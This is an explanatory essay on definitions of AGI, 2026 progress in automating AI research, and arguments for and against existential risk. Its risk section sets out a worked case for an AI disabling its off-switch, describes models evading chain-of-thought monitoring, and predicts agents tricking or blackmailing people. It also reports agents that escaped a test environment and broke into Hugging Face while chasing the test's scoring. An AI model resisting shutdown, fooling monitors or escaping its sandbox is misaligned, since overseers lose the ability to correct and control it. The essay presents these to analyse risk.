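# Artificial general intelligence: whether it is a coherent goal, and whether its risks deserve attention if the sceptics are probably right

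## What AGI means and what people dispute about it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is hypothetical AI that matches or exceeds people at most or all cognitive tasks, unlike a system that does one job, such as playing chess or recognising faces. Several of the largest AI companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, say they are trying to build it. Critics doubt that the term describes anything definite enough to be a goal. Researchers also disagree about whether highly capable AI systems would endanger humanity. People often treat these two questions as one, although answering either does not settle the other.

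### Where the term came from

The goal of AGI is older than the term. The scientists who founded the field at a Dartmouth College workshop in 1956 hoped for machines with something like the breadth of human intelligence. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would soon read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. Those machines did not arrive, and by the 1990s most researchers had turned to narrower problems. The best-known success of that period was IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 but could only play chess. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains that "AGI" caught on among researchers frustrated by this narrowing who wanted to return to the original goal.

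*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the first use of "artificial general intelligence" to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud on military technology. Gubrud meant systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and can be used in any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. In 2001 Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested the same term to Ben Goertzel as a book title, without knowing of Gubrud's paper. The book put more weight on learning, since an AGI had to be able to solve problems it did not know about when it was built.

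Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI when the term was new, remembers it as a pejorative. She says it distinguished researchers doing meaningful work from those supposedly wasting their time on games, even though the games later helped advance machine intelligence.

The meaning has also narrowed. Gubrud had factories and battlefields in mind. But robots continued to struggle with doing laundry and opening doors, and Mitchell says common definitions then stopped covering physical tasks. AGI came to mean a system that can do whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. Most definitions in use today keep that restriction.

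### The main definitions

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". The measure is work that people pay for, and a system that only matched humans at it would not qualify. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses a looser wording, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", and gives no measure.

*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Google DeepMind, replaces the single threshold with a series of levels. It rates a system on generality (how wide a range of tasks it can handle) and performance (how well it does them compared with people). An "Emerging" AGI equals or slightly beats an unskilled human over a wide range of non-physical tasks. A "Competent" one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks, an "Expert" one the 90th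 and an "Exceptional" one the 99th, while a "Superhuman" one outperforms everybody. The ratings depend on what a system can do, whether or not anyone has deployed it. Morris and colleagues think that "Competent" fits most earlier definitions of AGI but that "Exceptional" better fits the one in OpenAI's charter, so two leading companies can use the same word for different levels of ability.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to measure AGI. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and it takes its tests from the psychology of human intelligence. Ten abilities, including reasoning, mathematics, visual processing and several kinds of memory, count for 10% each, and a total of 100% means AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and its GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5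 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from experience. The weights are a choice, as Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge, and the total can mislead, because a system could score 90% with no long-term memory storage at all. The paper also rejects money as a measure. OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly treated $100 billion in profit as a mark of AGI, but the iPhone earns billions without being generally intelligent.

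In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, Field sets a much higher bar over a narrower range of work, telling respondents that AGI meant systems "better at STEM research than the best human scientists" (STEM is science, technology, engineering and mathematics). The blogger Scott Alexander, in *My AI Opinions* (2026), defines AGI by ordinary employment instead, as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs.

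These definitions can't be ranked from easy to hard, because they differ in the tasks they cover and the people they compare AI with. A system can pass a seemingly harder one and fail an easier one. An AI that outperformed the best physicists but forgot every conversation overnight could satisfy Field's wording and fail the test of Hendrycks and colleagues. One that replaced most accountants and paralegals but never had an original scientific idea might pass Alexander's test and fail Field's.

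### What AI can do in late 2026, and whether it counts

By late 2026 AI systems can write and repair large programs, work for long stretches as agents (programs that carry out a task step by step with little supervision) and do original mathematics. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), another Google DeepMind paper, lists some of the year's results. AI constructed a proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time. It proposed a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum speed-ups, written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. It translated a 500,000-line codebase between programming languages in under two weeks, and it found, validated and drafted patches for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. The hardest of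 these results still take a great deal of computing power. AI's weaknesses are more everyday. Alexander wrote in June 2026 that it gets confused, takes too little initiative, lacks awareness of its situation and tends to make things up.

Whether Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, counts as AGI depends on the definition. In 2023, the researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig called Claude and its rivals AGI, arguing that generality is what matters and that language models already had it. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, has suggested that today's models are AGI in a sense, since Claude writes code about as well as the company's top engineers.

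| Definition | What counts as success | Claude in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | Handling a wide range of topics, tasks and languages | Passes |
| Morris and colleagues, "Emerging" | At least the level of an unskilled human on a wide range of non-physical tasks | Passes |
| Morris and colleagues, "Competent" | The median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks | Fails, if Genewein and colleagues are right that current models are "not yet general enough" |
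| OpenAI's charter | Outperforming humans at most economically valuable work | Undecided: good evidence for software, little for most other work |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Full marks on ten human cognitive abilities | Probably fails: GPT-5 scored 57% in 2025, and lasting memory remains a weak point |
| Field | Better at STEM research than the best human scientists | Undecided: strong results in mathematics, thinner evidence in experimental science |
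| Alexander, *My AI Opinions* | Able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | Fails, in Alexander's judgement |

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, ran a similar exercise on the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many tasks. A definition based on task performance supported the claim. Three others did not: DeepMind's levels, the psychological test battery, and researcher François Chollet's measure of how efficiently a system learns new skills. The economic definition could not be applied without evidence that AI was replacing labour. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, on evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the individual results deserve limited weight. The disagreement between the definitions is harder to dismiss, because they measure different things. It would stop mattering in practice if a system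 met all the definitions.

Part of the confusion is about timing. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, separates three moments: when a capability first exists, usually inside the company that built it; when it enters widely used products; and when it visibly changes the economy or national security. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right.

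### Superintelligence, self-improvement and p(doom)

Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. A program that is unbeatable at Go does not qualify, because its superiority is confined to one domain. Genewein and colleagues set the bar higher still. Their superintelligence would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. (The date stops the imaginary experts from building a superintelligence and handing it the problem.)

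The route from AGI to superintelligence that worries people most is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then speeds up further research. AI systems already do some of this work by writing code and helping to prepare training data for their successors. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* predicts that AI doing AI research will determine the pace of progress "within the next few years".

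How explosive the process could become depends on the feedback. If capability x grows at a constant percentage rate, then dx/dt = kx, which is ordinary exponential growth, and x stays finite at every date. If better AI also raises the growth rate in proportion to x, then dx/dt = kx², and the solution, x₀/(1 − kx₀t), becomes infinite at the finite time t = 1/(kx₀). This is a "singularity" in the mathematical sense. No physical process reaches infinity. Experiments and training runs take time, energy and money even if no human is involved, and Genewein and colleagues expect such frictions to bend the curve into an S-shape eventually. Nobody knows at what level of capability that would happen.

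Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. A person's estimate of the probability that AI causes such a catastrophe is half-jokingly called their p(doom). Estimates range from effectively zero (Yann LeCun) to 99% (Roman Yampolskiy), both from computer scientists. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives a figure of about 50% for Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks.

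These figures are hard to compare because many experts give no time frame and "doom" may mean extinction, some wider catastrophe or permanent disempowerment, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out. Alexander, for example, sees a 20% chance that the first AIs too powerful for humans to stop will want to eliminate the human population. If they do not, he sees a 30% chance that humanity's potential is permanently curtailed in some other way, for instance under a regime with abhorrent values. His p(doom) is therefore 20% if doom means extinction, and 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.30, or 44%, if it means existential catastrophe in general. Both figures assume that AI becomes that powerful.

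### Two disputes, four positions

Whether AGI is a coherent goal, and one that research should be organised around, is a separate question from whether very capable AI would cause harm or let people cause it. An AI that could design a pandemic virus or run a campaign against power grids might arrive well before anything that deserves to be called AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues give such systems separate names for this reason, and the RAND report warns that dangerous capabilities may precede AGI under any definition. Someone could also think that AGI is a clear goal and that reaching it would be safe, and all four combinations of answers to the two questions have defenders.

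Shane Legg, who helped coin the term "artificial general intelligence" and has spent his career pursuing it, thinks AGI is a coherent goal and that its risks deserve attention even if the sceptics are probably right. He puts the probability of doom between 5% and 50%.

Ben Goertzel, whose book brought the term into use, supports the goal of building AGI but does not share the alarm about it. In a 2010 blog post he rejected the argument that an AGI built without a proof of its safety would very probably end the human race. One cluster of experts in Field's survey held similar views. They regarded AI as a controllable tool, tended to want AGI soon, and thought that warnings of catastrophe were overstated.

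Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, comes close to the opposite position, doubting AGI as a concept but taking its risks seriously. He has questioned whether "AGI" is a useful term and said in 2024 that he no longer thought of it as "a moment in time". Yet he signed the 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and in *Our principles* OpenAI expects periods when serious safety problems will have to be solved before it goes further. He doubts the label more than the ambition, since AGI is still in his company's mission statement. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, fits the position better. He finds "AGI" imprecise, prefers the term "powerful AI", and has warned repeatedly that it could end in catastrophe.

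LeCun has long objected that human intelligence is itself specialised, which would make "general" the wrong word for a machine that matched it, and he regards the existential danger as negligible. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) is also sceptical about both AGI and its danger, but on different grounds. It argues that AGI is impossible, because mathematics cannot adequately model the kind of system one would have to reproduce, and that fear of evil machines switching off mankind is hyperbole. Calling AGI impossible is different from calling it incoherent, since anyone who says that it can never exist must already have a fairly definite idea of what it would be.

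## The view that AGI is close and could be catastrophic

People who hold this view think that AGI already exists or is a few years away, and that it could cause an existential catastrophe. Someone can hold the first belief without the second. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, says AGI is here and treats its arrival as good news. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks machines are starting to outdo people in transformative ways and fears that nobody is prepared for the consequences.

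### Claims that AGI has arrived

The boldest claims came after OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September 2026. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The Australian magazine Information Age reported that he expected people to look back in a couple of years and date AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. He was most impressed by Astra's ability to operate a computer, filling in forms and working through spreadsheets faster than a person.

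Three days later Huang wrote on X, this time without hedging, that "AGI has arrived". He congratulated OpenAI and looked forward to another 400,000 Nvidia chips, but did not define AGI in the post, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). In March he had defined it as the ability to create a $1 billion company, as Roytburg recalls in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (2026). Nobody has shown that Astra can do that. Huang also has much to gain from the claim, because Nvidia sold the chips that trained Astra and invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February.

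Shortly before Brockman's briefing, Sam Altman called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", though he also said that it was "sort of" here or at least close. He thought declaring AGI would not matter, because his colleagues think in terms of continuous progress towards superintelligence. After the launch, he reposted an essay by Pachocki that called for extreme caution, and described it as important.

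The benchmark Brockman cited gives the claim limited support. ARC-AGI-3 tests how efficiently a system adapts to unfamiliar problems. Astra scored 99.9% in OpenAI's own harness (the software around a model that lets it take actions) and 62.7% in the standard one. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, called this meaningful progress but said it was not claiming AGI. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, confidently predicted that Astra would fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do.

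Investors do not seem to expect explosive economic growth either. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that real interest rates should rise by roughly one percentage point for each extra point of expected growth. If investors believed forecasts of 10% annual growth, real rates would be near 10%. They have risen by three or four points since 2021, and Halperin attributes part of that to spending on data centres. Research by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that long-term US Treasury yields have fallen by more than a tenth of a point on average around major model releases. Investors can be wrong, but they do not yet share the executives' confidence.

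### The plan to automate AI research

People who worry about AGI care less about whether Astra deserves the label than about what AI companies plan to do next. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), the essay that Altman reposted, Pachocki writes that OpenAI's first priority is to build an automated AI researcher. He says internal results give him "a strong expectation" that the present speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement. OpenAI's researchers already get 3.1 days of machine work for each day of their own, according to company figures in The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

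In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, with data up to May 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark report that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code being added to the company's codebase. They also report that the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. They concede that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code and ignores their value.

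A test that Anthropic repeats with each new model is harder to dismiss. Claude is given code that trains a small AI model and must make it run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times faster, while a skilled human needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so the result does not mean that real training runs became 52 times faster. It does show that a model can beat skilled people at improving a program once somebody has set the goal.

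It is less clear that models can choose goals well. Anthropic took 129 moments at which one of its researchers had gone down a wrong path, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether Claude's suggestion was better than the researcher's. It preferred the suggestions of the best model of November 2025 in 51% of cases and those of Mythos Preview in 64%. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice was already strong, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

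Favaro and Clark answer that research rarely depends on flashes of genius. Most of it is making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and AI is now good at that. The weakness in this answer is Amdahl's law, which they discuss themselves. If AI takes over a share f of the work and does it s times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of 1/((1 − f) + f/s). Even with infinitely fast AI, a company that automated 90% of its research would speed it up at most tenfold, because people would still do the remaining tenth at the old pace. At Anthropic, human review of code has already become a bottleneck. A tenfold speedup would still be enormous, and the limit rises as people hand over more of the work.

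### How fast the models are improving

The best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon, from METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks and records how long they take. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve for the probability of success, which can be written as p(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β). Here t is the human time, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the value of t at which the probability is one half.

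In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour, meaning they had even odds on tasks that take a skilled person that long. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update of 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimate that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, which is roughly tenfold a year. If that continued, it would reach 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, in late 2027.

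A model with a 27-hour horizon can't necessarily do every job that takes a person 27 hours. The tasks are mostly in software and related fields, and each has a clear measure of success. METR compares them to work for a new hire or freelancer who is new to the project, since an experienced employee would often finish sooner. Models do worse on messier tasks. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

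Statisticians have looked for faults in the curve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. This exaggerates some of the early growth but does little to undermine the recent growth, which is above that range. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much it matters that we are unsure how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could more than double or halve the horizons.

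The more serious doubt is whether success at METR's tasks carries over to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates of task length based on METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% reliability, the estimated lengths were 33 times those of the tasks AI handled at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google, and the gap was widening. So the trend is good evidence that AI is improving quickly at well-defined technical work, but much weaker evidence about the rest of a researcher's job.

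A small METR team also spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining Anthropic's performance data, computing power and staffing, and interviewing about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It was confident that extra computing power for training did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, as Lorica reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

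The speed-up could be anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 times if one includes other companies' models. Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence that METR's team found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The team saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

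Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks it is the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) starts from the fact that a model's capability depends on both computing power and algorithms. If computing power contributes growth at a rate c and algorithms at a rate a, then doubling the total growth rate while c stays fixed requires algorithmic progress to speed up by a factor of 2 + c/a. Cotra puts this factor at about 2.5 to 3, but widens the range to between 2 and 3 because the size of the speed-up is uncertain.

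Researchers also need computing power for experiments. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labour, so making progress 2 to 3 times faster requires speeding up labour 4 to 9 times. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra guesses that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times faster. Anthropic staff informally report a figure of about twelve. If the acceleration keeps feeding on itself, the extrapolation Cotra calls "naive" reaches superintelligence within a year.

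Her calculation also gives a reason for doubt. If researchers who work ten times faster only double the rate of progress, then limited computing power and a scarcity of ideas are offsetting most of their extra effort. Progress becomes self-accelerating only if each improvement in AI adds more research than the next improvement requires, and one year of partly redacted data is not enough to establish whether this is happening. Anthropic has nonetheless declared that it has met its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. According to its amended securities filing of 10 November, it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on what it has observed from current ones.

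### Why very capable AI might be dangerous

None of this shows that capable AI would do harm. The argument that it is dangerous depends on four further premises, none of which requires AGI in any strict sense.

The argument begins with how developers train AI models. They repeat a simple adjustment an enormous number of times, and whatever goals a model ends up with come from that process, not from a list the developers wrote. Pachocki describes AI as "grown more than designed". A company can reward good behaviour in training, but it can't be sure what the model has learned from the reward or how it will behave in situations that training did not cover.

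Pachocki sees a weakness in each of the two main methods of teaching values to AI models. The first rewards a model for following written principles while it learns to complete tasks. This works well on average but can fail in situations unlike those in training. The second trains the model on text that shows good conduct. Later training on very hard objectives can erode the effect, as the model learns to use good-sounding reasoning to justify whatever achieves the goal.

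AI developers have been observed to sometimes train the wrong goals into their systems, but the claim that this problem will outlast their efforts to fix it is an extrapolation. There is some evidence against it: Pachocki himself says Astra is significantly better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Instrumental convergence, the claim that systems with very different goals would pursue the same sub-goals, explains why a mistaken goal might matter so much. One such sub-goal is staying switched on. Suppose a system values finishing its task at 1, and people will switch it off before it finishes with probability p. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected value is 1 − p. If it can disable the switch, but doing so reduces that value by c, its expected value is 1 − c. It does better by disabling the switch whenever c is less than p, whatever the task is. The same reasoning applies to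 money, computing power and freedom from supervision, which are useful for almost any purpose.

This conclusion is not inevitable. A system that cared enough about obeying its operators would treat disobedience as seriously bad and leave the switch alone, and one that did not plan ahead would never make the comparison. Instrumental convergence is dangerous mainly if training has failed to instil the right values in an AI that plans well. Developers have seen agents get around obstacles to finish a task. It is still only a prediction that an AI will spend months acquiring power against its developers' wishes, or that, as Pachocki expects, some agents will pursue their own objectives by bargaining with, tricking or blackmailing people.

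Developers could still prevent a disaster if they could reliably tell when a model had gone wrong. That gets harder as models become more capable than the people and programs that check them. OpenAI's main method has been to read the chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it acts. The company tries not to train on this text directly, because doing so could teach a model to leave bad intentions out of it. Pachocki says the method is becoming less reliable because models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, which OpenAI has to supervise. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing any of it down.

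So one important safeguard is already visibly declining, and nobody knows whether a better one will replace it. Pachocki hopes to combine the existing safeguard with monitors that examine a model's internal activity. Anthropic has reported a more encouraging experiment, in which a team of Claude agents worked on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using about 800 hours of combined work and $18,000 of computing. But the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result suggests that AI could help make AI safe, though a developer would then have to trust the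 AI doing the work.

The remaining premise is that competition will stop developers from taking the time they need. The best evidence for this is the companies' own statements. Pachocki doubts that researchers collectively should greatly accelerate AI research, yet he says OpenAI is pursuing self-improving AI because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier. Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It thinks a company that stopped alone would mostly hand the lead to others, and that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos.

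Competition still leaves room for some restraint. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier-model development after a security incident in July, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Pachocki, who signed a July open letter asking the US government to pace AI development, hopes such slowdowns will become common. The pressure to race has been observed, but we can only guess whether companies and governments will give in to it when the danger is greatest.

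If all four premises hold, AI research could be where people lose control. Favaro and Clark describe how the rare faults of today's models might become more frequent and harder to understand as each generation builds the next. They consider it equally possible that the models would solve the problem, or be wise enough to stop. Other routes to catastrophe need fewer premises. Someone could use an obedient AI to design a pathogen, or a small group with a large computer could gain power that once required thousands of experts.

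### The evidence from 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Pachocki cites the incident as an example of values failing to carry over from training, since the agents refrained from manipulating people but took other actions well outside their task. The incident is also evidence that AI agents can cause real damage that nobody intended. It is only weak evidence that they seek power, because METR's investigation in August found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

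METR has since published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). Its best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from its July models low, mainly because the models were not capable enough, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training had made them safe. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

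In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in November 2026, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. It added that those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Sceptics can fairly cite the review as independent support for the view that current models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It does little to reassure people who expect rapid progress, because limited capability is the one protection that developers are working to remove.

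### Who holds the view, and how strongly

The view became respectable in public on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and public figures signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most-cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Their signatures showed that the concern extended beyond the fringes of the field. The statement included no probability, date or policy, so a signatory could have thought the danger very unlikely but still worth preventing.

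Some signatories have since become more insistent. In October 2026 Bengio published "If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies", urging safety-minded staff at the leading developers to quit. Hinton's estimate of about 50% is among the higher figures from eminent researchers.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the risk of human extinction within a decade at above 10%, according to the Center for AI Safety's September 2026 newsletter, "AISN #81". He considers current models low-risk, so his estimate is almost entirely about systems that do not yet exist.

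Scott Alexander's range of 20% to 44% is not directly comparable with Hubinger's figure, because it is conditional and has no ten-year limit. Both estimates of the risk of extinction are compatible with thinking humanity will probably survive. Mowshowitz is gloomier. He thinks everyone will probably die if AI research becomes fully self-improving as soon as a simple extrapolation suggests, though he allows that the estimates may be wrong or that the companies may stop.

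## The view that AGI is not a coherent goal

Some critics deny that AGI is anything definite, which both people who fear it and people who look forward to it assume. One group of researchers says that pursuing AGI leads AI researchers to choose bad goals. Yann LeCun says that no intelligence is general, including ours. Melanie Mitchell thinks that many AI researchers have the wrong idea of what intelligence is, and a team led by the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij says it has proved that nobody can build a human-like mind by training it on data. Strictly speaking, only LeCun argues that the idea is incoherent, while the others argue that AGI is a harmful, confused or unreachable goal.

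### AGI as a guide for research

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and 14 colleagues (2025) make the most detailed case against organising research around AGI. They describe six "traps" that lead a field to choose its goals badly. The traps are older than the current excitement about AGI, but the paper argues that talk of AGI makes each of them worse.

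They call the first trap the illusion of consensus, in which people use the same word and assume they want the same thing. When the investor Masayoshi Son announced the Stargate data-centre project at the White House, he promised President Trump AGI within the presidential term. Margaret Mitchell, one of the 16 authors (not to be confused with Melanie Mitchell), told Tech Policy Press that she wondered what people who heard this thought Son meant.

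A vague goal also makes weak experiments easier to defend, a problem the paper calls supercharging bad science. In one case, researchers treated a model's ability to connect objects with their wider visual context as evidence of "imagination", without asking whether that ability resembled human imagination. If nobody says in advance what would count as progress towards AGI, a team can try many things, see what works and present the result as though it had confirmed a hypothesis.

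Presuming value-neutrality means treating a choice about values as a technical matter. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that calling something intelligent, like calling someone healthy, is partly a value judgement, in this case about which abilities are worth having. Their argument applies even to definitions that look free of opinion, such as Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of "universal intelligence", which measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

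In a goal lottery, researchers adopt a goal because of luck or money. Deep learning revived in the 2010s partly because chips that were good at parallel processing happened to be available. Researchers now chase top scores on popular benchmarks because they bring funding and prestige, even though they are a poor guide to how a model performs in use. The paper counts OpenAI's definition of AGI, which emphasises economically valuable work, as another example.

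Generality debt is named after technical debt, programmers' term for work that gets harder the longer they put it off. A company that promises a general tool can postpone deciding what the tool is for. The paper lists eight things that researchers have meant by "generality", from the variety of tasks a system can do to performance that people find surprising. A general tool is also harder to test, because engineers normally check a product under its standard operating conditions, and a system advertised for every environment has no standard conditions.

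The last trap, normalized exclusion, is that a few companies set a goal that is supposed to serve everybody. They leave out the people their products affect, experts from other disciplines, and researchers who cannot afford the computing power. In one of the paper's examples, image-recognition software from several large companies mistook Black people for gorillas, and the fault persisted more than eight years after it became known.

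Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers name specific goals, pursue many of them by many methods, and let more communities and disciplines help choose them. They accept that a single shared goal is sometimes necessary, as it may be in responding to climate change. If AI research must have one, they would want it to be supporting and benefiting human beings.

The paper considers the obvious reply that AGI needs a better definition. It says that Morris and colleagues' levels of AGI avoid some of the traps, and that someone might yet find a version of AGI that avoids the rest. But much of AGI's appeal is that it offers the field one unifying vision, which is hard to reconcile with having many specific goals. The word has also acquired a cultural meaning that no definition can remove, so people will go on projecting utopias and disasters onto it.

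This argument is convincing about how the word misleads, but less convincing about how much damage it does. The paper gives examples of each trap but doesn't compare the quality of AGI research with that of other AI research, and benchmark-chasing was already common among people working on narrow problems. The proposed replacement is hardly more precise, because people disagree about what benefits human beings at least as much as they disagree about intelligence. The paper proposes that people settle this through democratic deliberation, but they could settle the meaning of AGI the same way.

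Their strongest point is that even a perfectly defined AGI could absorb money and computing power that would do more good elsewhere. This is an argument about priorities, and a supporter of AGI can answer it by pointing to what general-purpose models already do for programmers and mathematicians. Settling it would require knowing what the same resources would have achieved in other uses.

### Whether any intelligence is general

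In a talk in Paris, which Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribed, LeCun called AGI "kind of a misnomer" because human intelligence is quite specialised. His colleagues at Meta spoke of "advanced machine intelligence" instead. By December 2025 he was calling the concept of general intelligence "complete BS" on the podcast The Information Bottleneck. Fast Company (2025) quotes his reasoning that people are general across all the problems they can imagine, but there are many they cannot imagine.

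Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect", The Decoder reported. He accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, which would have to cope with every environment a computer could simulate. Hassabis called brains "extremely general" and argued that they are general in the same way as a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer), because they could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Elon Musk sided with Hassabis.

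LeCun and three co-authors replied two months later in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They doubt that brains are like Turing machines, but say the resemblance would not matter because real people have limited time, memory and attention, and so can handle only a tiny fraction of the possible problems. They argue that we feel general because we cannot see our own blind spots.

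A learner with limited memory can store only a tiny fraction of all possible rules. A rule that gives a yes-or-no answer for every combination of n yes-or-no inputs must cover 2^n combinations, so there are 2^(2^n) possible rules. A memory of K bits can distinguish at most 2^K rules, so a learner that could store any possible rule would need at least 2^n bits. With only 100 inputs, that is about 10^30 bits, more than all the world's computers hold.

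This is correct, but it applies to every finite machine, so it is not evidence that people are specialised in a way that an AI could avoid. Almost all of those rules are also patternless lists of answers that nobody would want to learn. If being general means mastering them, nothing is general and the word is useless. Hassabis was using the word in a more ordinary sense, in which one thing can be more general than another.

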